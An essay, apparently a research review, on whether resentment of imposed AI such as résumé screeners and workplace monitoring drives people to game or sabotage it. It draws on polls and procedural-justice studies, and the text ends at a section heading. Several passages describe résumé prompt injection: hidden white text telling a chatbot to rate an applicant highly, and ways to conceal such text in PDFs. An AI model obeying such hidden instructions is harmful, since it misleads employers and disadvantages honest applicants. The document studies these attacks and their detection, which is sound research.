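# Public resentment of imposed AI and the will to subvert it

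## What counts as an imposed deployment and as adversarial use

Many people now have to deal with AI systems that they did not choose and cannot easily avoid. These are imposed deployments. For example, an employer may install software that scores employees' work, a company may put a chatbot in front of its support staff, or a recruiter may use a language model to rank job applications. Some of the people affected try to trick the system or break it. Computer-security researchers study how they do it, and psychologists and sociologists have long studied why people resist rules they think unfair. Both fields bear on whether people try harder to subvert an AI system when they think its operator has no right to run it.

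Perceived legitimacy is a person's belief that whoever runs a system has the right to do so and does it fairly. This belief can be wrong, since applicants may be outraged by a lawful and accurate screening tool or see nothing wrong with a biased one. Adversarial use means deliberately making a system fail at or work against its operator's purpose, so a confused customer who accidentally crashes a chatbot does not count.

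In July 2025, Tom Oliver, a 23-year-old applying for an engineering job in Britain, followed a tip from TikTok and added a line of white text to his résumé telling a chatbot to rate him highly. The line was invisible on the page but readable by software. The recruiter, Louis Taylor, found it only after turning all the text black, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report. Security researchers call this trick prompt injection, which means placing text where an AI system will read it in order to change what the system does.

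Oliver said that recruiters use AI, so no human reviews the application, and "You just need that first chance." When Taylor phoned, the conversation was part apology, part laugh. None of that sounds like resentment, and hope of an interview explains all of it. Fame Razak, a London consultant who did the same thing, came closer to a complaint about legitimacy: "If it's OK for them, then surely it's OK for me." But Razak may have come up with that justification afterwards.

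Better evidence would come from removing the gain. An applicant who only wants an interview would stop hiding text once the trick stopped working, while a resentful one might carry on, even to their own disadvantage. A researcher could also keep the gain the same and vary how legitimate the screening seems. Two groups would apply for the same job through the same screener with the same odds, but only one would be told why the employer uses it and what it checks. If the uninformed group hid more text, gain could not explain the difference. (Offering one group a human reviewer would spoil the test, because it would also change the odds.) Razak's remark also suggests a mixed case, in which applicants cheat for gain but have no qualms about it because they feel recruiters broke the rules first. Resentment would not be their reason for cheating, but perceived illegitimacy would still lead more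 applicants to cheat.

Real applicants' motives are at least this mixed. *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025) describes candidates as both desperate for work and angry at recruiters' use of AI. Max Leaming of the staffing firm ManpowerGroup told Dodds that a recruiter or résumé service may have added the hidden text, in which case the applicant's feelings don't explain why it is there.

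### Dislike, imposition and illegitimacy

People who talk of a "backlash" tend to conflate disliking AI, feeling that someone has imposed it, and thinking that its operator has no right to use it. A person can easily hold one of these attitudes without the others. A programmer who loves coding assistants may resent an order to use one. A traveller may be unable to avoid a face scanner at a border and still think the state has the right to use it.

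Survey answers also show that people can want more control over AI and still be willing to use it. Pew Research Center's 2025 study *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* found that 57% of Americans thought they had little or no control over the use of AI in their lives. About six in ten wanted more control and 17% were comfortable with what they had, yet nearly three-quarters were willing to let AI help at least a little with everyday tasks.

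When people dispute an operator's right to deploy AI, they tend to object to particular uses. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 adults in July and August 2026. Of these, 72% had used a major AI tool. But depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted no AI at all in hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure, and fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision unsupervised.

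Workplace complaints about AI are also mixed. Merchant (2026), in *Why office workers are turning against AI*, discussed an analysis of employee reviews on the jobs site Glassdoor. In 2019, 81% of the reviews that mentioned AI were positive, but by 2026, 53% were negative. Of the complaints, 20% were about replacement by AI, 14% about tools that employers forced on staff, and 10% about AI in worker communications or surveillance. Another 9% of the critics thought their company was moving too slowly on AI. Counting every negative review as resentment of imposed AI would misclassify these reviewers, who wanted faster adoption.

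The distinctions matter because each attitude suggests a different route to misconduct. Imposition alone may set off psychological reactance, the urge to regain a freedom that feels under threat. Legitimacy has more to do with procedural justice, the fairness of the way an organisation reaches a decision rather than of the outcome (whether it gives people a voice, stays neutral, shows respect and explains itself). Plain dislike may only lead people to stay away.

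### From avoidance to sabotage

Most of the ways people respond to an AI system they resent do not harm it. The table grades responses by how directly they attack the system's purpose, not by how blameworthy they are.

| Response | What the person does | Example | Adversarial use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Stays away from the system | Changing search engine to escape AI summaries | No |
| Workaround | Gets the task done by another route | Using an unapproved tool instead of the company's | Usually not |
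| Gaming | Feeds the system misleading input to get a better result for oneself | Hiding a list of skills in white text | Yes |
| Deception | Presents something false as fact | Showing an age check somebody else's face | Yes |
| Sabotage | Acts to damage a system, its data or its reputation, with or without any gain | Handing in bad work so that an AI tool looks useless | Yes |

There is no sharp line between gaming and deception, but gaming doesn't require a false statement. For example, a job applicant may really have all the skills listed in hidden text on a résumé. Sabotage means causing a failure, so honest criticism that reports one doesn't count, even if it ruins the product's reputation.

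Workarounds are hard to classify because only some of them defeat the system's purpose. An employee who does a task by hand because the official tool is slow leaves the tool's purpose intact. Bypassing an age check or content filter counts as adversarial use because the system is there to stop people getting past it. Hiding one's face from a camera meant to identify everyone who walks by also counts.

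Scholars of protest draw the lines differently. *Resistance in the data-driven society* (Milan, 2024) defines resistance as intentional action in opposition to someone or something, arising from a refusal to conform or to accept the status quo. It lists three defensive tactics, which are self-defence (such as encrypted messaging), avoidance and subversion, and three others, which are literacy, counter-imagination and advocacy. Subversion ranges from shoppers swapping loyalty cards to muddle a supermarket's records to Hong Kong protesters in 2019 taking down "smart lampposts" that they feared held facial recognition. All of Milan's tactics carry political intent, which adversarial use does not require. Oliver's adversarial use, as far as anyone can tell, had no such intent. Resistance can also occur without adversarial use, as when a privacy activist quits a platform.

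Defining sabotage loosely produces alarming numbers. The AI firm Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 2,400 knowledge workers, half of them executives, and reported that 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) explains that "sabotage" included refusing to use AI tools, using unapproved ones, pasting company information into public chatbots, tampering with performance reviews, and deliberately producing little. Only the last two are sabotage in the sense used here. Refusal is avoidance, using an unapproved tool is a workaround, and people may paste confidential text into a chatbot just for convenience. The 29% is therefore a very poor measure of how many people set out to damage anything.

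### Six kinds of imposition

Imposed deployments differ in what they take from people and in what people could gain by subverting them.

1. An employer watches its staff. Electronic monitoring is the use of software or sensors to record and assess people's work. Americans widely opposed AI that tracks workers' movements or analyses their faces in Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers*, a study from 2023.
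2. An employer tells staff to use an AI tool. In the survey by Rutgers University, 31% of employed adults said their job required AI.
3. An organisation uses AI to judge people, such as job applicants or borrowers.
4. A company puts AI between its customers and its staff, so that reaching a human becomes hard or impossible.
5. A company uses people's work or their street without asking. An illustrator discovers that a developer trained a model on her drawings; a resident finds driverless cars outside the door. These people may never use the system at all.
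6. A provider restricts what people can do, for safety's sake. It does so through a safeguard, a measure meant to stop anyone using an AI system to cause harm, such as a refusal, a filter or an age check.

Hiring is a poor place to look for resentment, because an applicant who games an AI screening system could be acting out of resentment or simply trying to get the job. A resident who damages a driverless car gets nothing for it, which rules out gain as a motive, but boredom or showing off could still explain the damage. Safeguards raise a different complication, because defeating them may harm people who neither operate nor use the system.

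### The argument

The case for taking resentment seriously as a safety matter has four premises.

1. Many people feel that AI systems are imposed on them and that the operators lack the right to run them.
2. That feeling increases the number of people who try to subvert a system, or the effort each of them makes.
3. The increase is large enough to matter beside other motives, such as gain, curiosity and the weak guilt people may feel about cheating a machine.
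4. Those who write safety plans treat the number and effort of adversaries as given.

The conclusion is that how an operator introduces a system affects how safe it is.

The argument as it stands has a gap. Even if resentment leads people to subvert AI, how the AI is introduced matters only if it affects their resentment. If people resented a monitoring tool equally however their employer introduced it, the first three premises could all be true and the conclusion false. The fourth premise only explains why the conclusion would be news to anyone who plans for safety.

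The second premise mentions both numbers and effort because an increase in either makes a successful attack more likely. Suppose that *n* people each attack a system once, independently, and each has a probability *p* of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand, an invented figure, that chance is about 10% with a hundred attackers and about 63% with a thousand. While the product of *n* and *p* is small, doubling each attacker's effort, if that doubles *p*, raises the chance about as much as doubling the number of attackers. The formula suits cases where a single success is enough to cause the harm, as when somebody publishes a method for defeating a filter. Real attackers copy one another, as Oliver copied TikTok, so their attempts are not independent.

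A threat model describes who might attack a system, why, and with what skill and how much effort. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, wrote one for an applicant like Oliver. The applicant wants to sway the screening in their favour with text that human readers cannot see. The applicant knows that employers commonly use automated screening but cannot inspect or query the particular system. The applicant also controls the whole PDF, and so can hide text by matching its colour to the background, shrinking it to one point or smaller, placing it off the page or putting it in a layer that does not display.

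It is a sensible model for building a detector, but it assumes a fixed motive that doesn't vary with how the employer introduced the screener. Zhang and colleagues went on to count the attackers and found hidden injections in roughly 1% of résumés. Red-teaming, which means paying or inviting people to attack a system to find its weaknesses first, has a similar limit. Red-teamers work for the fee or the challenge, so the exercise can reveal how a system fails but gives little idea of how many members of the public will try to attack it.

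### Opinion polls against rising use

Dislike of AI is the easiest part of the first premise to establish. NBC News polled 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that 26% had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one. Only the Democratic Party and Iran had worse net ratings.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent American surveys that all recruited respondents at random. More respondents were negative than positive about AI in all five, though the numbers varied a good deal with the wording. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% took it, leaving 52% more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac asked about harm and good, 55% said more harm and 34% said more good. Pew's ratio of concerned to excited has risen from about two to one in 2021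 to more than five to one now. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults.

People are more likely to say AI is bad for society than bad for them personally. In ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57% called AI bad for society, while 49% called it bad for them personally and 50% called it good.

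Meanwhile, AI use keeps rising. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, although the question had changed somewhat. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% had used AI to research topics that interested them, up from 37% a year before. Young adults use chatbots most and are also the wariest, with 48% of those under 30 expecting AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. The Rutgers researchers found that anger rose along with use. The share of Americans who call themselves angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

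The growth in AI use is a real problem for the claim that the public rejects AI wholesale, but less of a problem for the first premise. Some of the growth is involuntary, because some jobs require people to use AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which many searchers never asked for. One respondent in Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* complained of having "no option to not use it", and another had switched search engines and email provider to avoid it. A person can also ask ChatGPT for recipes at home and still resent the software that screens their job application.

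Direct measures of imposition are scarcer and weaker. Talker Research (2026), a commercial pollster, found that 46% of 2,000 American adults thought AI nearly impossible to escape, and another 29% saw it mostly as something that social media or work pushes on them. More of the same sample viewed AI positively (40%) than negatively (30%), unlike in the random samples, and sampling may be part of the reason. The Rutgers survey also used a nonprobability sample, with quotas and weights. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up for, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%.

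The available answers about the operator's right to run a system mostly concern AI companies, not the organizations that impose the system on people. Gottfried and colleagues found that about six in ten Americans were not confident that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported that three in five people in Britain were not fans of the AI giants. But a job applicant objects to the employer who installed the screener, and these questions don't cover employers in that role. The Rutgers answers on hiring, loans and parole come closest to a judgment that nobody should run such a system. So the first premise looks sound for AI that judges people, plausible for AI that employers mandate, and mostly untested for the other kinds.

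Even perfect polling of attitudes would not show what people do, and people both overreport and underreport their own behaviour. *41% of Job Seekers Are Hiding Secret Text in Their Resumes*, from the careers blog The Interview Guys and not a strong source, compares surveys in which about 40% of candidates claimed to use prompt injection with company scans that find hidden text in 1% to 10% of résumés. The scans surely miss some hidden text, and some respondents surely boast or misunderstand the question, so a questionnaire can't reliably show how common the behaviour is.

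Polls are also designed to describe most of a population, and subversion may be the work of very few people. If one person in a hundred would go as far as sabotage, NBC's sample of 1,000 voters would include about ten of them, too few to draw conclusions about their reasons. Anger at AI and tricks against it have both grown since 2024, but this is weak evidence that the anger causes the tricks, because over the same period more employers have begun screening with AI and more videos have explained how to fool it. An employer who wanted to know whether resentment drives cheating on its own system would learn more by introducing the system differently at two similar sites and counting attempts to cheat at each.

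## Why perceived illegitimacy might make people resist harder

Most research on why people defy authority concerns police, courts and employers, not AI. It suggests four possible reasons why someone who thinks an operator has no right to run a system might try to subvert it: they may feel no duty to obey, want to regain a lost freedom, stop feeling guilty about cheating, or have no safer way to object. These explanations predict different behaviour, and the wish to regain a freedom may not depend on legitimacy at all.

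### The duty to obey

The psychologist Tom Tyler argued that people obey authorities largely because they think they ought to, whatever the risk of punishment. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he surveyed a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone in spring 1984, and 804 of them again a year later. Respondents reported how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering. According to Tyler's *Obeying the Law in America*, the study compared three influences on compliance: how likely people thought punishment was, how legitimate they thought the authorities were, and whether they thought the offence was wrong. Views of legitimacy and morality both influenced compliance.

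Tyler also theorized that legitimacy comes from procedural justice, which leads people to believe that officials have a right to their power and to feel bound to obey even when a decision goes against them. By the same reasoning, an applicant who thinks an employer has a right to use an AI screener would feel bound to send an honest résumé. The second round of interviews let Tyler see how attitudes and behaviour changed, but a survey can't rule out that something else, such as a strict upbringing, causes both respect for the law and obedience to it.

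Tyler noted that some Americans see nothing wrong with copying software or ignoring parking laws. People may feel the same way about hiding keywords in a résumé to get past an automated screener. If so, respect for the screener's operator is one of the few moral reasons left not to do it, and losing that respect would matter more than it would for burglary, which most people think is wrong in itself.

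### The urge to regain a freedom

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance in 1966. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026) review the research since then in *Don't Tread on Me*, and explain that people feel reactance only over freedoms they know about and feel able to use. A customer who used to phone a bank's staff should therefore react more strongly against a new chatbot than one who never could.

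The direct way to restore a freedom is to do the forbidden thing. When the American drinking age rose from 18 to 21, college students who became under age drank more. People may also encourage others to break the rule, or turn on whoever imposed it. If nothing works, they may give up. But Laurin and colleagues describe studies suggesting that people rationalise new restrictions, so that ice-hockey players who value fighting would come to defend a ban on it. People might therefore sabotage an imposed AI system, or they might accept it.

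Brehm thought that even a well-justified restriction arouses reactance. Sittenthaler, Steindl and Jonas (2015), in *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*, tested this on 57 students in Salzburg, who imagined phoning a landlord about a flat. In one version the landlord refused to let to students and hung up. In another he also refused, but apologised and explained that student tenants had caused trouble before. In a third the caller got the flat. On a five-point scale of felt reactance, students averaged 3.84 after the curt refusal, 3.78 after the explained one and 2.19 when they got the flat. Their wish to retaliate, for example by posting a review to ruin the landlord's reputation, followed the same pattern (3.20, 3.14 and 2.09). Their heart rates rose after both refusals, but later when the landlord explained himself.

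If the same holds for AI, an employer who explains a compulsory tool but keeps it compulsory will arouse as much reactance as one who explains nothing. But the evidence is weak. With about 19 students per group, the study could have missed a reduction in felt reactance of as much as 0.4 points from the explanation. The explanation was also poor, since many students would think it unfair to turn away every student because of a few bad tenants. The "legitimate" refusal may therefore not have seemed legitimate to them.

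People also differ in how prone they are to reactance. Rosenberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which a message calling COVID-19 vaccination mandatory aroused more reactance than one calling it voluntary, but only among people already prone to it. Imposed AI may likewise provoke only a minority, but that could be enough to cause trouble.

### Cheating with a clear conscience

Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, argued that people usually avoid doing wrong because they expect to reproach themselves for it. They can switch off this self-reproach without changing their moral standards, which he called moral disengagement. *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996) lists eight ways people do this. They can claim that the act serves a good cause, give it a softer name, compare it with something worse, shift responsibility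 to an authority, spread it over a group, play down the harm, dehumanise the victim, or blame the victim for provoking them. Fame Razak, the consultant who hid text in a résumé because recruiters use AI too, was in effect blaming the recruiters for starting it.

Bandura and colleagues gave 799 schoolchildren near Rome 32 statements that excused acts such as fighting, lying and stealing. They also asked the children, and their parents, teachers and classmates, how the children behaved. Those who accepted more of the excuses expected to feel less guilt, brooded more on grievances and behaved worse. Bandura and colleagues argued that people often brood without acting, but are more likely to act out their resentment once self-reproach no longer restrains them. In *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (2002), Bandura also observed that people find it easier to do harm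 when they can't see anyone suffer from it. This applies to an applicant who fools a screener, because they never meet the rival who loses the interview.

Glenn Walters tested whether this process connects legitimacy to crime, using data on 1,142 men aged 18 to 20. According to an abstract in *New Developments in Procedural Fairness* (2017), a digest of research, men who saw the law as less legitimate were more willing to excuse wrongdoing and, through that, more likely to offend later. None of the alternative pathways Walters tested was statistically significant. The digest also describes research by Adam Fine and colleagues on 1,216 teenage boys after a first arrest. The boys' attitudes to the justice system predicted reoffending only among the more mature of them.

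Moral disengagement removes a restraint on causing harm without giving people a reason to cause it. It could explain why Razak had no qualms, but not why someone would damage a system when they had nothing to gain.

### Resistance by people who cannot protest

The political scientist James C. Scott studied people for whom open defiance was too dangerous. *Weapons of the Weak* (1985) draws on his fieldwork in a Malaysian rice-growing village in the late 1970s, where combine harvesters had replaced much of the paid harvest work the poor relied on. The poor still needed the richer farmers for land, work and charity, so they rarely objected openly. Instead they worked slowly, gossiped, stole rice and feigned ignorance. Some people put sand in the combines' fuel tanks or smashed engine parts. Groups of women were slow to plant rice for farmers who hired the machines.

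Such acts need little organisation, and the victim can seldom prove who did them or why. Scott concluded that outward compliance is weak evidence of what people accept. An employer whose staff use an imposed AI tool without complaint may be facing the same hidden resistance as those farmers.

Scott also rejected any neat division between resistance and gain. A labourer who steals a landlord's rice gets food and revenge, and may not know which mattered more. This makes resentment very hard to measure, because some people have both motives at once.

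If Scott is right, covert resistance should be rarer where people can object safely. The recollections of 16 retired garment workers interviewed in the 1980s fit this. Even those who had felt badly treated seldom stole or broke rules in response. They put up with it or complained to the boss or the union.

### One pay cut, two explanations

*Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) examined whether justification alone affects misconduct at an American company that made small mechanical parts. After losing two large contracts, the company cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of its plants to avoid layoffs. Greenberg followed those plants and a third for 30 weeks, from ten weeks before the cut began to ten weeks after it ended.

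At Plant A, which had 64 workers, the company president held a 90-minute meeting. The president expressed regret, showed charts of the company's cash flow, promised that everyone at the plant would take the same pay cut, and spent about an hour answering questions. At Plant B, which had 53 workers, a vice president took about 15 minutes, blamed the lost contracts without giving details, and offered to take one or two questions before catching a plane. Greenberg randomly chose which plant got which meeting. The 66 workers at Plant C kept their full pay.

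Representatives from head office, who did not know Greenberg's hypotheses, took inventory every week outside working hours. The theft rate was the percentage of tools, supplies and other stock not explained by known waste, sales, use or depreciation. Workers also rated the fairness of their pay in questionnaires scored from 20 to 90.

| During the pay cut | Plant A: full explanation | Plant B: brief explanation | Plant C: no cut |
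|---|---|---|---|
| Theft rate | 5.7% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Perceived fairness of pay | 59.6 | 40.2 | 61.0 |
| Workers who resigned | 5% or less | 23% | 5% or less |

Theft rates at the three plants did not differ significantly before the pay cut or after it ended. Workers at Plants A and B lost the same amount of pay, but those at Plant A rated their pay almost as fair as workers at Plant C did. During the cut, Plant A's theft rate was 3.2 points below Plant B's, which is about three-fifths of the gap between Plants B and C. The size of the cut can't explain that difference, but the way the company justified the cut may well explain it.

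The main weakness of Greenberg's study is that it had only one plant per condition, so Plant B's workers may have been more tolerant of theft under pressure. The meetings also differed in several ways at once, so the president's rank or apology may have mattered more than the charts. Workers at Plant A may also have been more confident that their pay would be restored.

The resignations raise another doubt. People who plan to leave have less to fear from dismissal, so some of the extra theft at Plant B could reflect a weaker deterrent. Greenberg acknowledged that the angriest workers might have stolen things on their way out, but had no theft figures for individuals. His text also says that workers at Plant A better understood the basis of their pay, but the published scores for understanding are higher in Plant B's row. Someone probably swapped the rows, but the error makes it harder to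 check whether the explanations worked as intended.

Greenberg also could not tell whether the thieves wanted to make up their lost wages or to hurt the company. Nobody recorded whether the thieves had any use for the missing items. A later laboratory version had the same ambiguity. According to 1cademy's *Greenberg's (1993) Study on Procedural Justice and Employee Theft*, a page of study notes, students who heard only a curt explanation of their pay rate were more likely to take more than they were told they were due.

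*Correlates of Employee Theft*, a survey of staff at 18 fast-food restaurants, offers similar evidence. How fair employees thought procedures were and whether they considered theft deviant helped explain how much theft they saw around them, but fairness of pay and job satisfaction did not.

### Gain and the chance of getting caught

A simpler account of most rule-breaking comes from the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 modelled offenders as people who weigh what they stand to gain against the likelihood and severity of punishment. On this view, staff steal more after a pay cut because they need the money, applicants hide text because it might work and recruiters rarely notice, and complaints about the employer are mostly excuses. If so, attacks on an AI system should depend on what attackers can win and how likely the operator is to catch them.

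An experiment by Scott Rick, Leslie John and George Loewenstein is evidence against the view that only gain matters. CBIA's *Employees Might Cheat More for Less* reports that the researchers paid participants either 5 cents or 25 cents for each answer the participants said they got right. If only gain mattered, the better-paid group should have cheated more. But when participants knew about both rates, those on 5 cents cheated more often, although each false claim earned them only a fifth as much. These participants were bothered by unequal pay, however, and had no particular reason to doubt the experimenters' right to run the task.

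### Does fair treatment cause compliance?

The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep accept that people who regard the police as legitimate tend to obey the law. But in a 2017 review, they argued that nobody had shown that seeing the police as legitimate causes people to obey the law, or that changing how police treat people would change how many break it. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020), they looked at newer research and came to much the same conclusion, though they found encouraging signs that some community policing improves people's opinion of the police.

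Tyler replied in 2017 that experiments and other causal studies from outside policing gave reformers enough to act on. Tammi Walker's research on American universities is one example. Walker showed students different procedures for handling sexual assault complaints, and fair procedures made them more willing to cooperate with the authorities even when the outcome was unfavourable. Tyler and colleagues had also argued in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing* (2015) that decades of relying on sanctions had failed to solve the problem of public trust.

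Nagin and Telep say their objection goes beyond a demand for a randomised trial. They think family, community and history shape people's views of the police over a lifetime, so a few polite encounters won't change those views much. They also doubt that fair treatment reduces theft or violence, because laws against those have wide and lasting acceptance whatever people think of the police.

Only part of this carries over to AI. Nobody has a lifetime's experience of AI résumé screeners, and there is no long-standing agreement that fooling one is wrong. But employees have years of experience with their employer, and if those years have gone badly, a courteous memo about new software may not make up for them.

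Researchers also disagree about how fair treatment works, if it does. The American Judges Association's *Procedural Fairness Works* (2015) quotes an abstract in which Kristina Murphy, Ben Bradford and Jonathan Jackson note that earlier research had attributed its effects to both legitimacy and social identity, roughly the sense of belonging to the group that an authority represents. Posch's doctoral thesis tested these causal explanations using a Scottish policing trial and several experiments on people in Britain and the United States. Fair treatment affected how legitimate people thought the police were, and Posch traced the effect to a personal sense of power rather than social identity. That would fit an explanation of AI resentment based on control, but the evidence is about the police.

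David Thacher, in *The Limits of Procedural Justice*, shares the doubts about causation. He also argues that a tactic still needs moral and legal scrutiny even if it helps police gain compliance. The same applies to AI, because an employer could use a sympathetic presentation to win acceptance for a system that employees would be right to reject.

*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) reports a large randomised trial in which 28 officers patrolled 120 high-crime streets in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. Half the officers took a 40-hour course in fair treatment and patrolled half the streets. The others had a half-day briefing and patrolled the rest. Observers who did not know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts. The officers who had taken it gave people more say, were less often disrespectful,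 and made over 60% fewer arrests than the others.

Recorded crime fell by 14% on their streets relative to the others over the nine months, and residents were less likely to think that police harassed people or used too much force. But residents of the two sets of streets rated the police about equally on legitimacy and procedural fairness. Weisburd and colleagues concluded that the results do not support Tyler's model, in which better treatment works by raising legitimacy. Other officers still did about 40% to 50% of the policing on those streets, which may have diluted the effect on opinion.

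The evidence that crime fell is somewhat weak. Calls from the public to report crime fell by a statistically insignificant 9%, and fewer arrests could mean fewer recorded crimes, although recorded crime fell by more than average in Cambridge, where police made few arrests anyway. If crime did fall, better treatment can reduce misconduct without improving people's opinion of the authority. An employer who introduces AI considerately might then see less cheating, even if staff still think the employer has no right to use it.

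### A decision rule

*Mechanisms of Legal Effect* (2023), by Tyler and Avital Mentovich, starts from the psychologist Kurt Lewin's formula that behaviour depends on both the person and the environment. The rule below combines the two in a similar way. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A person tries to subvert a system if

*b*·*p* + *g* > *c* + *q*·*s* + *m*·*L*

On the left, *b* is the benefit of succeeding, *p* is the chance of success and *g* is the satisfaction of hitting back. On the right, *c* is the effort, *q* is the chance of getting caught, *s* is the penalty and *m* is the moral reluctance to attack a fully legitimate system. *L* is perceived legitimacy, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

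Let *b* = 100, *g* = 0, *c* = 2, *q*·*s* = 5 and *m* = 10.

| Situation | *p* | *L* | Left side | Right side | Attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System seems legitimate | 0.1 | 0.8 | 10 | 2 + 5 + 8 = 15 | No |
| System seems illegitimate | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 + 5 + 2 = 9 | Yes |
| System seems legitimate, but a better trick is available | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20 | 2 + 5 + 8 = 15 | Yes |

With *p* at 0.1, the person starts cheating once *L* drops below 0.3. The same person would also start cheating, without any resentment, if *L* were 0.8 and *p* rose above 0.15. Counting attempts alone would not show whether the employer had lost legitimacy or people on TikTok had found a better trick.

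The four mechanisms affect different parts of the rule. A weaker sense of duty lowers *L*. Moral disengagement lowers *m*, reactance raises *g*, and Scott's villagers kept *q* low by acting covertly. In Greenberg's study, making up lost wages would count towards *b* and revenge towards *g*.

Legitimacy can change the right-hand side by at most *m*, which may be small if people feel little guilt about cheating a machine. With *m* = 1 and the other numbers as before, the right-hand side never exceeds 8, and the person cheats however legitimate the system seems. If *q*·*s* were 50, the person would not cheat even at *L* = 0. Through guilt, then, legitimacy changes the decision only for people who are already close to cheating.

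The rule also covers only whether people try, not how hard they try. Suppose extra effort improves the chance of success and leaves the risk of getting caught unchanged. More effort is then worthwhile as long as it adds more to *b*·*p* than to *c*. Neither *g* nor *m*·*L* affects that comparison, so resentment would produce more attackers without making any of them work harder. But if hitting back is satisfying only when it succeeds, the left side becomes (*b* + *g*)·*p*, and a resentful attacker has a reason to put in more effort. Many people probably feel this way, but that assumption needs its own evidence.

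### What a study must hold constant

Telling only one of two groups why an employer uses a screener isolates the effect of legitimacy only if the effort, gain, odds of success, chance of getting caught and penalty are the same for both. Explanations can change several of these at once. Telling applicants what a screener checks also tells them what to fake, and telling employees how a monitoring tool works may convince them that it will catch them. Both groups should therefore get the same facts about how the system works and what happens to people who cheat. Only the operator's reasons for using the system, or the way it decided to use it, should differ.

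People act on what they believe the odds are, so the researcher should ask about those beliefs as well as fixing the real odds. The researcher should also check that perceived legitimacy changed, because in the police trial crime fell but legitimacy did not. The study should assign many people or sites at random, which Greenberg could not do with three plants, and observe real attempts rather than rely on ratings of an imaginary landlord. Recording how long people spend and how often they try again would show whether resentment makes people try harder, as well as making more people try.

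Testing for reactance requires a separate comparison. Researchers could give some people a real choice about using the system and others no choice, then give half of each group a good justification. If compulsion increases attacks equally with and without the justification, reactance is the better explanation. If the justification reduces attacks even among people who have no choice, legitimacy is the better explanation. People must be able to gain the same amount by cheating whether or not they have a choice.

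Finally, some participants should have nothing to gain from attacking. Under the rule, when *b* is zero, even people who have lost their scruples have no reason to make a small effort, so anyone who still attacks must be getting some satisfaction from it. If more of these participants attack when the system seems illegitimate, revenge becomes a much better explanation than fun.

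## Workplace monitoring and rule-breaking

Studies of workplace monitoring offer the most direct evidence on whether people misbehave more under a system imposed on them, because researchers have counted how often monitored workers cheat, steal and slack off. Employees can seldom refuse monitoring, and it has spread quickly. Global demand for monitoring software more than doubled in April 2020, when the pandemic sent office staff home, according to *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022).

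Studies conflict on whether monitoring reduces rule-breaking. Monitoring made people cheat more in one experiment and less in another, and theft fell at hundreds of restaurants after managers began tracking it. Most of this research concerns ordinary software, cameras and recorded phone calls, and only a few studies involve AI.

### Cheating under surveillance

The main evidence that monitoring backfires is a survey and an experiment by Chase Thiel of the University of Wyoming and colleagues, published in *Stripped of agency* (2023). The survey covered more than 100 American employees, some of whom were monitored at work. Monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage workplace property, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose.

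Thiel told BRINK News that the research counted everything from sabotage and theft to turning up late. Damaging property can be sabotage as this report uses the term, but taking a long break is not. The survey also can't show whether the monitoring or the rule-breaking came first, since an employer with a theft problem has a good reason to install cameras.

To address that problem experimentally, the researchers gave another 200 employees a series of tasks, told half of them they would work under electronic surveillance, and then gave everyone an opportunity to cheat. Those who thought they were under surveillance cheated more.

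Thiel and colleagues attributed this to a shift in responsibility rather than to resentment. Monitored participants tended to say that whoever oversaw the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour, while unmonitored participants took responsibility themselves. Shifting responsibility to an authority is one of Bandura's eight forms of moral disengagement, and people can do it without anger. They may feel that an employer who takes over the job of keeping them honest is also responsible for their honesty.

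The researchers also varied how fairly they treated participants. The administrator was more respectful to some than to others, and only some received a cash reward they had been promised. Monitored participants cheated less if they felt fairly treated. This comes close to testing the second premise, because the monitoring stayed the same while the fairness of the people running it changed.

The unpaid reward makes financial gain a possible motive again. People may cheat to recover money they think they are owed, as some of Greenberg's factory workers may have done after their pay cut, without doubting anyone's right to monitor them. Rudeness costs participants no money, so an effect of respect alone would be better evidence. But the article for managers describes the two changes together, and it reports which groups cheated more without giving the size of the difference.

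Participants broke the rules of a task while they thought someone was watching. That defeats monitoring meant to keep people honest, but no one attacked the monitoring system itself by tampering with the software or feeding it false data.

### An algorithm or a person watching

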